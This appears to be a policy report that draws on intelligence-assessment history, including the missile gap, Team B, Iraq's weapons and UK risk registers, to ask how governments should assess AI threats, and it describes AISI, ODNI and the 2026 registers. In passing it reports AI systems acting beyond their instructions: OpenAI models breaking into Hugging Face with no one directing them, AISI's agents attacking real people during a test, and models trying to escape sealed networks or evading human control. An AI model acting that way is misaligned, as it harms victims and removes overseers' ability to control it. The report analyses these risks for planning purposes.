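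The head of Army intelligence argued that this lack of evidence was significant, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Others replied that American spy planes had never photographed large parts of the country. The argument served the Army's interests, but it was correct. An agency's interest in a conclusion is a good reason to check its argument carefully, but doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

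Better evidence ended the dispute. In August 1960 the first successful spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the earlier spy-plane flights combined. A memo dated 6 September 1961, published by the Office of the Historian, still gave estimates for that summer ranging from "a few" to 125. Two weeks later, every agency that took a position except the Air Force accepted 10–25, and their forecast for mid-1963 included the true figure. Satellite photographs also supported the agencies' earlier estimate of 250–300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The agencies had got that number about right despite their interests.

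### Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders see the agency's secret evidence and write rival estimates. One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles and another studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, both technical questions. The third, chaired by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet aims. People usually mean this panel when they say "Team B".

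Pipes's panel complained that CIA analysts counted weapons carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The panel judged that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win such a war. The question was worth arguing about, since Soviet military writers did discuss winning a nuclear war. The CIA had also overestimated Soviet missile numbers in 1960 and then underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy in the later 1960s.

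The panel then let its view of Soviet aims shape its view of Soviet weapons. It found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, but instead of lowering its estimate, it suggested that they might already have done so without the Americans noticing. It also expected them to have perhaps 500 of the new Backfire bombers by early 1984. They had about 235, according to Anne Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise.

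A Senate subcommittee reviewed the Team B exercise in 1978. It liked the idea of competing estimates but criticised the panel on Soviet aims because nearly all its members came from one side of the debate. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its forecasts from 1974 to 1986 and found that it had repeatedly overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces. The CIA's official estimates were therefore too high even without Team B's additions, though some historians think pressure from Team B and its supporters raised them.

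The CIA economists who corrected the bomber forecast were also outsiders to military analysis, but they brought new evidence. Pipes's panel had the same evidence as the CIA and a different opinion about Soviet leaders. For AI, a second organisation that runs its own tests is likely to be a more useful check than a committee that reads the first organisation's results.

### Iraq's chemical weapons

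In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical weapons and was making more. They put the stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes, much of it made in the previous year. After the war, investigators found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) blamed part of the error in those assessments on "layering", which means building a new assessment mainly on earlier judgements, with little new evidence. The committee accepted that this is often necessary but objected that the analysts had not carried forward the uncertainty in each earlier judgement. If each of four judgements is 80% likely to be right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are right is only 41%.

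President George W. Bush appointed a commission that examined the same estimate and reported in 2005. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq follows the chemical weapons judgement from one step to the next:

| Judgement | What analysts relied on | What investigators found after the war |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks were moving chemical weapons | Satellite pictures of a distinctive tanker truck and other suspicious signs at about 11 sites | Ordinary maintenance and supply work at one of the most suspicious sites |
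| Iraqi forces already had the weapons | The number of truck movements | No chemical munitions at the two most suspicious sites |
| Iraq had restarted production | The belief that its forces had the weapons | No credible sign of production after 1991 |
| Much of the stockpile was new | The belief that production had restarted | No stockpile |

Iraq had used these trucks to carry chemical weapons in the 1980s, so it was reasonable to be suspicious of them. But they could have been there to supply water or fight fires. The agency that interpreted the pictures had warned that satellite images alone can't prove or disprove a link to chemical weapons.

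Analysts estimated the size of the stockpile differently, partly from gaps in Iraq's old accounts. In 1999 they had estimated that Iraq had between 10 and 100 tonnes and might have the ingredients for another 200. In 2002 their new range started at 100 tonnes, the top of the old one. The agencies admitted having "little specific information" about the stockpile, but a reader could easily remember the tonnage without that warning.

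Another error came from a change in satellite coverage. From March 2002, analysts thought they saw more truck movements, which suggested that Iraq was becoming more active. But American satellites had begun taking more pictures of the sites that spring, and not all the analysts fully understood this. The Commission thought the extra pictures might explain at least part of the increase. Reports of AI-assisted attacks could similarly rise because security companies had started looking harder for signs of AI.

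Agents' reports seemed to support the estimate, but the agencies rated none of the reports on chemical production as highly reliable. Analysts also drew confidence from their colleagues' work on biological weapons, reasoning that if Iraq was hiding mobile germ laboratories, it was probably hiding chemical weapons too. The evidence for the laboratories came mostly from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. American intelligence officers had not been able to question him directly before the war.

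Another man who claimed to know about the laboratories had seemed to confirm Curveball's account. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that this second source was a fabricator, but it didn't withdraw the original report. Analysts had to remember the warning themselves, and the false report appeared in the October estimate and then in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. In 2005 the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which assessments relied on which sources. Organisations that test AI could cause the same problem if they corrected a result without telling everyone who had used it.

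Both American inquiries looked for political pressure on the analysts and found no evidence of it. The Senate committee postponed the question of whether officials' public statements had gone beyond the intelligence. Its staff tried to judge the evidence without using what investigators discovered after the war, so the committee's criticism of the analysts was not pure hindsight.

According to an account carried by Global Policy Forum, Lord Butler's British review of July 2004 found that analysts had overreacted to earlier errors, so that worst-case estimates, "shorn of their caveats", risked becoming the "prevailing wisdom". The most important of those errors probably came to light in 1991, when agencies discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought. In the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics also said American analysts had failed to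 "connect the dots". The Senate committee thought this criticism had probably made the analysts readier to see an Iraqi weapons programme.

The British government left out more of the uncertainty when it published a dossier on Iraq in September 2002. According to RFE/RL (2004), Butler called it a serious weakness that the dossier omitted warnings about the limits of the intelligence from the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior body for British assessments. PBS (2004) reports that Butler also thought the dossier should not have claimed, in the form it did, that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The Acronym Institute notes in its summary that Butler did not accuse politicians of deliberate distortion. People can mislead the public without lying if each of them passes on a slightly firmer version of a claim than the one they received.

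### Two joint centres

Governments have also tried to solve the handoff problem by putting analysts from different agencies in one organisation, often called a fusion centre. The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised MI5 for not raising its threat level for Indonesia before bombers killed 202 people in Bali in October 2002. In June 2003 Britain set up the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) in MI5's headquarters, with staff from the intelligence agencies, the police and several government departments. Its analysts, not ministers, were to set the threat level for international terrorism.

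On 26 May 2005 JTAC lowered the British threat level from "severe general" to "substantial". On 7 July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. The New York Times later obtained an assessment in which JTAC had judged that no group currently had both the intent and the capability to attack the country.

The parliamentary committee's 2006 report on the bombings found that lowering the level had not been unreasonable given the available intelligence. The committee thought the change was unlikely to have made the emergency services less alert. JTAC could not have learned of the plot by pooling evidence if none of its members knew of it. MI5 had come across two of the bombers during an earlier investigation, but had not identified them as planning an attack and had given priority to other suspects.

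JTAC took a lack of evidence as reassuring, as the Army had with Soviet missiles in 1960, but only the Army was right. The difference was how likely analysts were to see what they were looking for if it existed. By September 1961 the Americans thought they had good coverage of more than half of the area where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. With half the area covered, the chance of missing all of 20 randomly placed launch complexes would have been about one in a million. A single complex would have been missed half the time, as would a single plot if MI5 were watching half of the likely plotters.

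An AI analyst should therefore be more reassured by finding no evidence of widespread criminal use, which would leave many victims, than by finding no evidence of one secret model in one laboratory.

The American equivalent of JTAC is the National Counterterrorism Center. The commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks found that agencies hadn't combined the information each held about the hijackers. For example, the CIA knew two of them had connections to al-Qaeda but did not tell the FBI in time. The commission recommended a joint centre, and the government created one in August 2004.

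On Christmas Day 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him a month earlier, and other reports pointed to a plot by al-Qaeda in Yemen. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2010 review listed 14 failures. It found that analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had not connected reports they already had, and that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking every terrorist threat. It also criticised how the centre had organised its work.

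These two cases suggest that access to the same files is not enough. Even if AI testers and threat analysts worked in one building, somebody would still need the job of asking what each new test result meant for the current assessment. The cases can't show whether joint centres prevent more attacks than they miss, because the successes are mostly secret and nobody knows what would have happened without the centres.

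### Comparing both sides

During the missile gap debate, American officials argued so much about Soviet missiles that they paid too little attention to their own. The United States was ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. Intelligence agencies are poorly placed to notice such a lead because their job is to study foreign forces, while others are responsible for their own country's forces.

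In 1973 the Pentagon created the Office of Net Assessment to compare both sides in one analysis. Andrew Marshall, an economist, ran it until 2015. Besides counting each side's weapons, the staff considered training, supplies, military doctrine and costs, how these were changing over the years, and how each side's choices affected the other. They usually identified problems and opportunities and left it to officials to recommend what to buy.

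For example, an analyst who reads that a rival has bought 500 new bombers will probably consider this bad news. A net assessor would also ask how many the home country's air defences could shoot down, what the bombers cost, and what the rival could no longer afford as a result. The assessor might find that the home country is safer than before, or that its defences depend on one radar network that the bombers could easily destroy.

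AI threats need this approach because the same models help both attackers and defenders. When a new model finds software flaws twice as fast, criminals may find more flaws, but companies can also fix more of them before criminals exploit them. Whether the danger grows depends partly on how quickly companies install the fixes. A new model that makes a bank safer may put a hospital with old equipment and few technicians at greater risk.

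Net assessment has weaknesses. Analysts need frank information about their own side's failings, and a company may not want to tell the government how slowly it fixes its flaws. The work is slow, which matters more for AI than for bombers that take ten years to build. Most of Marshall's assessments are still secret, so outsiders can't check how accurate they were.

### Can capability be enough?

Some AI policy writers argue that threat assessment should rest on capability alone, because nobody can reliably tell what an AI system intends. They also cite Pearl Harbor and the September 2001 attacks, where officials had warning signs and did not act on them. If the danger turned out to be smaller than feared, they argue, the extra monitoring would have cost little.

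There are good reasons for this. Intentions can change in a day, while defences may take years to build. JTAC's assessment before the London bombings also shows the danger of relying on a judgement that nobody has both the intent and the capability to attack.

The missile gap shows how reading an estimate of capability as a forecast can mislead. The 1957 estimate of 500 missiles by the end of 1962 described what the Soviets could do, and as an upper limit it may have been right. But they had only 91 launchers by the middle of 1963. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senators attacked the new standard as suspicious, though it brought the estimates closer to the truth.

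Analysts made a similar mistake about aluminium tubes sought by Iraq. Most agencies believed that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The WMD Commission found that by asking whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge, analysts had effectively set aside evidence that the tubes were better suited to rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. More generally, the Senate committee found that analysts presumed that if Iraq could do something to advance its weapons programmes, it would.

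An assessment of capabilities alone also can't rank threats. France could destroy many American cities with its nuclear missiles, but no sensible American analyst would put France near the top of a list of dangers. Monitoring capabilities can also be expensive and risky. The scare that began in 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American spy plane that was looking for launch sites, and the United States had to end its flights over the Soviet Union.

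Guessing at intent has not worked much better. The Air Force defended its high missile forecasts by arguing that the Soviets wanted military superiority, and Team B reasoned similarly. Analysts did best when they could observe what the other side was doing, as they could with satellites in 1961. They had a similar chance in Iraq in late 2002, when United Nations inspectors visited a suspected biological weapons plant and found no sign of such work. Many analysts dismissed the finding because they thought the inspectors were inexperienced and the Iraqis were good at hiding things.

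Evidence besides capability and intent is useful for assessing AI systems, too. Suppose a company runs two copies of the same model. One can use the internet and the company's passwords, and nobody checks what it does. The other works in a sealed network where staff review every action. An assessment based on capability alone would rate both copies the same, although the first is clearly more dangerous. Past incidents also show what models have done, even if nobody can explain why.

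The capability-only rule makes most sense for precautions. An engineer designing a sealed test network should assume that the model will try to escape, since a strong barrier is useful whatever the model intends. But an analyst telling a minister how likely an escape is should not start from that assumption, because the forecast would then present the worst case as the expected one.

### AI in the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

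Every year the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, publishes their joint view of the main threats to the country. The latest is ODNI's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). ODNI (2026) summarised it for senators in an opening statement that mentioned AI in two places.

The first was cyber attacks, a threat ODNI expected AI would "likely accelerate". It also expected attackers and defenders to use AI to work faster and better. Its one example was an extortion operation in August 2025, in which criminals used an AI tool against government, health and emergency organisations and religious institutions. The details match a case that Anthropic published that month, so ODNI may have relied on Anthropic's evidence about the misuse of its own model.

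The second was technology in general. ODNI called China the most capable competitor in AI and reported that China aims to replace the United States as the world leader by 2030. It noted that armies had already used AI in recent wars to help choose targets, and that AI could help people design weapons. ODNI also said it was critical that humans stay in control of AI, including machines that might act on their own against Americans' interests.

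ODNI covered states, criminals and AI systems that act without instruction, which is a reasonable range of threats. It was much vaguer about how large these dangers would be or when they would arrive. Its judgement that AI would "likely accelerate" cyber threats would be correct whether attacks became 5% faster or ten times faster. The 2030 date is China's goal, not a forecast that China will reach it.

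The same statement was far more precise about missiles. ODNI estimated that the number threatening the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Anyone can check that forecast in 2035, as historians have checked the missile forecast from 1960. ODNI gave senators no comparable forecast for AI and no probability that people would lose control of it, though counting missiles is easier than measuring AI, and a short speech has little room for detail.

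## How do national risk registers handle AI forecasts?

British officials must give a probability and a date for every danger they list, whereas ODNI could leave AI without either. They assess the most serious risks to the country in the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and publish a version of it as the National Risk Register (NRR). The July 2026 edition has 95 entries, from floods to an attack on a NATO ally. None is about AI itself, because officials put AI in a separate category of slow, long-term risks.

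### How a risk gets its score

A cyber attack on a water company is one of the newest entries in the UK's risk register. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials choose risks after consulting scientists, practitioners and other experts. A lead department, normally the one that handles the subject day to day, then takes responsibility for each risk and assesses it.

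The department starts with a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the risk after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the scenario for water. An attacker gets into the systems that run a water company's equipment and plants destructive software, leaving the company unable to monitor or control the equipment. A large population loses water and sewage services, and recovery could take several months.

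Next, the department estimates how likely the scenario is. It uses data and models for floods and accidents. For attacks, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), officials assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine the three into one percentage. The estimate for the water attack was 5–25%. An AI forecast is relevant to both capability and vulnerability, since better AI models could make attackers more capable and could also find a water company's flaws faster than its staff fix them.

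The department then scores the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including deaths and injuries, essential services, the economy and the environment, and combines these into one impact score. The water attack got a 3, or "moderate". The government's examples of harm at that level are 41–200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. Finally, panels of experts, each with an independent chair, challenge the department's work.

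Officials convert the percentage into a score using this scale:

| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario happening | Terms on the probability yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Everything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |
| 4 | 5–25% | "Highly unlikely" |
| 3 | 1–5% | "Remote chance" |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | "Remote chance" |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | "Remote chance" |

The scale separates rare events well, which makes sense because most national emergencies are rare. It is much worse at showing a probability that is already substantial and rising. If a department gave some automated attack the 25–35% chance that NCSC meant by "unlikely" in 2025, the attack would already get the top score. It would still have that score if the chance later rose to 90%. (A register entry would describe a nationally damaging attack, which is less likely than an automated attack of any kind.)

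Lower down the scale, a department could raise its estimate for the water attack from 6% to 24% because of AI, and the score would stay at 4. Officials who see the percentage would notice the change, but the public probably would not, particularly as the government combines some sensitive risks into a single point on its published chart. That point marks the group's average score, so if one of six scores rises by 1, the average rises by only a sixth.

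The government shows uncertainty by drawing lines on either side of each score. For a widespread digital outage, one of the new entries, Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Ranges this wide are candid but give planners little guidance.

Better analysis can also change a score greatly even when the risk itself has not changed. The impact score for a failure of water infrastructure rose from 1, the lowest, in the 2025 register to 5, the highest, in 2026. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) attributes the increase to further analysis of the effects on essential services. If officials could misjudge the loss of drinking water by four points on a five-point scale, we should not expect their first scores for an AI emergency to be accurate.

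### Two years or five?

In December 2021 a House of Lords committee on risk planning objected that the government looked only two years ahead, too short a time to prepare for extreme events. That limit no longer applies to every risk, though some critics still cite it. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 register and the classified assessment completed in 2022, gives five years for non-malicious risks, such as floods and accidents, and two for malicious ones, such as terrorism and cyber attacks. The same periods apply in 2026, and the Cabinet Office combined them when it wrote in its July report that departments assess risks over "two to five years".

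The government uses a shorter period for malicious threats because they can change much more quickly. That is sensible, but it makes the scores harder to compare. Suppose a flood has a 12% chance of happening in five years and a cyber attack has a 12% chance of happening in two. Both score 4, but if the risk of the attack stays constant, its chance over five years is 1 − 0.88^2.5, or about 27%, which would score 5.

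Critics also mention a likelihood floor, below which officials leave a risk out. The registers of the early 2010s had something like one, because their lowest category for natural hazards and accidents began at 1 in 20,000 over five years. Today's lowest category is "under 0.2%", with no lower limit. The published test for including a risk is whether it would do substantial damage at a national level.

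Officials still leave out "highly unlikely" versions of each risk when they write the scenario. That phrase means a 10–20% chance on the yardstick and 5–25% in the register. A department that applied either range literally could ignore a 15% chance of very fast AI progress when deciding how bad an attack might be. The government can't mean this, since it lists whole scenarios that are far less likely, but it doesn't give a number for what to exclude. A department could also combine its own worst case with a forecaster's high estimate.

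Ministers have sometimes described the rules inaccurately. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to an MP in October 2025, Jarvis (2025) described the register's risks as "likely to occur over the next two-five years", but most of them are not likely to occur in that period.

### AI in the register, 2023 to 2026

The government added AI to the 2023 register as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The entry had no scenario or scores. Officials wrote that AI brought a range of potential risks and that its transformative impact was uncertain, but they mostly listed policies, such as a planned summit on AI safety. Their examples of harm were more misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a less competitive economy.

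In January 2025 the UK government reused the same sentence about misinformation and competitiveness, and listed "impacts from use and capability" of AI among its chronic risks. That July it published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 such risks and has a chapter on AI.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026) replied, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a chronic risk, that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis did not say whether the next register would include them.

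So officials had already written such scenarios, but in DSIT's own register. Departments across the government plan from the NSRA, and so do the local resilience forums, in which police, fire services, hospitals and councils prepare for emergencies together. They may never see a scenario that appears only in DSIT's register.

The next edition came out on 14 July 2026 with seven new risks. In its guide the government lists these additions:

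- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure, such as data centres
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- "digital resilience failure", based on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024
- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas network

The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) also names a cyber attack on police systems, which doesn't appear separately in the guide.

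AI is in the background of these entries, always as a tool that makes a familiar danger worse. The Cabinet Office wrote that it had added the cyber risks "amid a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence". In the guide, the government explained that AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lets less skilled people carry them out. It also promised to keep monitoring how AI affects the other risks. The entry on democracy covers harassment, hacked documents and a deteriorating online information space, but officials discussed AI deepfakes among the country's longer-term challenges instead.

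This approach fits the evidence on crime quite well, since the attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn 2026 were ordinary break-ins that AI made easier. It fits the summer's other incidents poorly, because no criminal or foreign state directed the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

The classified assessment may contain more than the public register, since the government acknowledges leaving some highly sensitive matters out of the register and can now update the NSRA whenever the evidence changes. But if the NSRA had contained a loss-of-control scenario in February, one might have expected Jarvis to mention it in general terms instead of referring to DSIT.

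### What happens to a forecast of sudden progress?

The government gives three reasons for keeping chronic risks out of the register. Emergency planners find a list limited to emergencies more useful. Chronic risks usually call for changes in policy, while acute risks may require ambulances, troops or evacuations. Probability and impact scores are also less useful for chronic risks, because these are continuous and affect many systems at once.

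These are good reasons in the case of climate change. It is already happening, so it makes no sense to ask how probable it is over five years, though it does make sense to ask this about a severe flood. Officials therefore treat climate change as a chronic risk and floods as acute risks that depend partly on climate change.

They intend to treat AI in the same way. At each update of the NSRA, departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the acute risks they own. In principle, a forecast of faster AI progress should reach the department responsible for water and change its estimate for the attack.

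In an invented example, the department puts that estimate at 6%. Forecasters then report a 20% chance that AI will soon let unskilled criminals carry out such attacks. If that happens, the estimate should be 40%. The new estimate is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12.8%, more than double the old one. But the score is still 4, as it would be if the department had ignored the forecast. Readers would have to check the department's working to find out whether it had considered sudden progress.

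A forecast that AI systems will become able to evade human control fits most naturally in the UK's Chronic Risks Analysis, because no acute risk entry covers that threat. Officials prepared the analysis by gathering evidence, holding workshops about possible futures and mapping how the risks could affect one another, but they didn't estimate probabilities. They described the result as a snapshot and plan to publish another before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

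The method can help with planning under uncertainty. The government advises businesses to combine several chronic risks into a scenario and trace its consequences from one year ahead to 20. In its example, firms face a surge of AI-designed ransomware while they struggle to hire people who can defend against it. A company could learn a lot from that exercise. But the exercise doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of such a surge by 2028, and a finance minister choosing between flood defences and AI precautions would want to know whether it was 2% or 40%.

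The categories fit risks where a slow change causes sudden events, as a warming climate causes floods. But AI progress can itself be sudden, as Mythos Preview's results in April 2026 showed. A jump in capabilities isn't an emergency, so it doesn't belong in the acute register, and an analysis that officials revise every few years won't cover it in time.

Officials elsewhere in the government have been considering faster change. In March 2026, Narayan told an MP that the government was preparing for various AI risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative impacts" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, Narayan announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and wrote that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI systems act beyond their instructions (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The register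 defines an acute risk as a discrete event that needs an emergency response. By October, ministers were building such a response to something that the July register still treated as chronic.

If officials write an acute entry for loss of control, they will have to decide whether to class it as malicious. The formula for malicious risks starts with the attacker's intent, which may not exist or may be impossible to establish. If officials class it as an accident, they have to look five years ahead rather than two. Over five years, AISI's time horizon for cyber tasks would grow about 180-fold if it doubled every eight months and about 7,000-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. Neither figure deserves much trust. Officials could reasonably use the two-year period for an AI accident as well, since they chose it because threats can change quickly.

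The government already scores events with very little history, such as a nuclear exchange between other countries, and gives each score a confidence rating, so weak evidence alone doesn't explain why it treats AI differently. There are still reasons to leave AI unscored. Any number that officials gave for loss of control would be largely guesswork, and readers can mistake a guess in an official table for a measurement. Some planners may also prefer methods that don't need likelihoods.

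### The pandemic that planners expected

Covid-19 is the best test so far of how the register performs when a danger differs from the one in the scenario. Officials had for years ranked a pandemic among the country's most serious risks. Before 2023 they based the reasonable worst case on influenza. They reasoned that any new disease that spread through the air would behave similarly, so a plan for influenza would largely work for it too.

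In the influenza scenario in the UK's 2017 register, up to half the population fell ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. In a separate entry for new infectious diseases, several thousand people fell ill and up to 100 died. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, but it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, which is within the range given for influenza.

The influenza scenario was right about the number of deaths, but planners also needed to know how to prevent them. Because they expected influenza to spread too fast to stop, they concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead. They did not build a large system for testing people and tracing their contacts, which is useful against a disease that spreads more slowly and often without symptoms.

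The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised officials for relying on a single scenario and for planning for the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. It recommended that they assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, consider long-term risks alongside short-term ones, and study how the two interact. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the National Security Risk Assessment's method for the government, also wanted officials to use several scenarios and pay more attention to how one emergency can set off another.

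The government now considers all five routes by which diseases spread, and its main pandemic scenario is an unknown "disease X" with a 5–25% chance of occurring in five years. The scenario still has up to half the population falling ill, although the government notes that the real share could be higher or lower.

Planners could repeat the influenza mistake with AI by assuming that preparations for a cyber attack will also work for an AI system that acts by itself. Much of the preparation does overlap. A hospital that has lost its computers needs paper records and working backups whoever caused the problem, and the government deliberately plans for consequences that many emergencies share. But the ways to stop the harm differ. Police can arrest a criminal gang, and diplomats can put pressure on a state. To stop an AI agent, officials might need its developer to shut it down within minutes,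 which requires a contact at the company, the legal power to insist and a way to identify the model responsible. Officials planning only for an attack by a gang would probably not arrange these things.

The pandemic also shows that a high ranking can achieve little. The influenza scenario was near the top of the list, and officials rehearsed it in a 2016 national exercise that exposed serious weaknesses. They had not fixed many of these when Covid-19 arrived. An entry for AI would give departments and local planners a reason to prepare but would not ensure that they did.

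### Who should write the assessment?

In Britain, the department that assesses a risk is usually also responsible for preventing it, a weakness that extra scenarios wouldn't fix. The department knows the subject and can act on what it finds, but a frank assessment may embarrass its ministers. This conflict is particularly awkward for AI because DSIT promotes the AI industry and also keeps the AI risk register. DSIT is also AISI's parent department, so it probably has better evidence about AI models than any other department.

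In the Netherlands, a network of research organisations assesses national risks. Its members include the public health institute RIVM, the applied research organisation TNO and the Clingendael Institute, which studies international relations. The Dutch intelligence service also takes part. The government commissions the assessment and chooses the policies, but the network's analysts write the scenarios and judge their likelihood and impact. The assessment they published in 2022 compared dozens of scenarios, from floods to cyber attacks, by the harm each would do to six national interests, such as physical safety, the economy and political stability.

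A network like this could let an AI forecaster and an intelligence analyst work together on the same scenario, without either working for the minister whose policies they might criticise. In Britain, though, outside researchers may not see the secret evidence behind a threat, and a department may give less attention to an assessment it did not write. The British expert panels, which have independent chairs, already provide some of the same challenge, but only after the department has chosen the scenario and produced its first scores.

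Before 2020, Dutch analysts also made a severe influenza pandemic their leading example of a deadly outbreak, despite their independence. Health experts in many countries shared that expectation, so moving the work from a ministry to an institute would not have changed it. To avoid the mistake, someone would have had to ask what other kinds of pandemic were possible and whether the existing plans would work against them.

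## How do AI institutes and security agencies work together now?

The UK, the US and the European Union divide the work on AI threats differently. To compare them, it helps to ask who has access to the models, who holds secret intelligence, who writes the threat judgement, and who must act on it.

| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | AISI, if developers agree | CAISI and security agencies, mostly by agreement | The AI Office, by law |
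| Secret intelligence | GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 | The NSA, the CIA and others | Member states' own agencies |
| Threat judgement | NCSC for cyber attacks; unclear for loss of control | ODNI and the agencies it coordinates | ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, for cyber attacks; member states for most other threats |
| Action | Ministers, who have no specific power to stop a release | The Commerce Department and other agencies | The AI Office, which can order a model off the market |

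European officials have the strongest legal powers over models and the weakest ties to intelligence agencies. Britain's AISI works closely with NCSC but can't make a company hand over a model. The American government has given an intelligence agency a large part in testing and has published little about how the tests work.

### An institute without legal powers

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November.

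AISI tests whatever developers agree to share, because it was not created by an act of Parliament. In 2024, Computer Weekly wrote that MPs were concerned by reports that AISI had failed to get early access to some models, even though companies had agreed to early access at a summit the year before. Access has improved since then. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere had signed agreements with the government that included a commitment to work with AISI.

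In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained no new legal powers, but it did gain a team on criminal misuse, which it runs with the Home Office, and was to work more closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

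That December AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of two years of test results. It covers what models can do and how well their safeguards work. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that AISI's findings feed into "day‑to‑day engagement" with national security partners, and that NCSC and defence science agencies work closely with the institute. Beaumont adds that AISI held exercises and briefings to help those partners plan for new capabilities.

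Conversation is a good way to hand over a finding, because the analyst can ask what it means. But it leaves little record of which test conditions the analyst was told about, and outsiders can't check. Analysts also need to keep asking, because findings go out of date. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. An analyst still using the older gap would expect criminals to get a new ability two or three months later than they probably will.

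AISI belonged to DSIT, the science department, until Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke the department up. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy and the job of getting the public sector to use AI. A new AI Taskforce in Burnham's own office leads the overall strategy. Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) says that Narayan, previously a more junior minister, became the first AI minister to sit in the cabinet.

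Moving AISI from DSIT to the Cabinet Office did not remove the conflict of interest, because the Cabinet Office now both promotes AI and employs the people who test it. But AISI now shares a department with the officials who compile the national risk assessment and the staff who support the Joint Intelligence Committee. The government did not say in its announcement who would take over DSIT's AI risk register, which contained the loss-of-control scenarios.

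In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an article for the Institute for Government, Dunlop called the reorganisation a mistake. Such changes take time and money, and three departments now have to coordinate what one used to do. The objection is reasonable for digital policy in general, but for AI threats, being close to the prime minister and the intelligence staff may be worth some disruption.

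### Preparing for incidents with AI agents

On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that NCSC and AISI were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that a major incident of this kind could happen faster and spread more widely than those governments are used to.

Neither body could do this alone. NCSC knows how to contain an intrusion and help the victims, while AISI knows how the models behave and whom to call at the company that made them. AISI also has direct experience, because its own agents attacked real people and organisations during a test in July.

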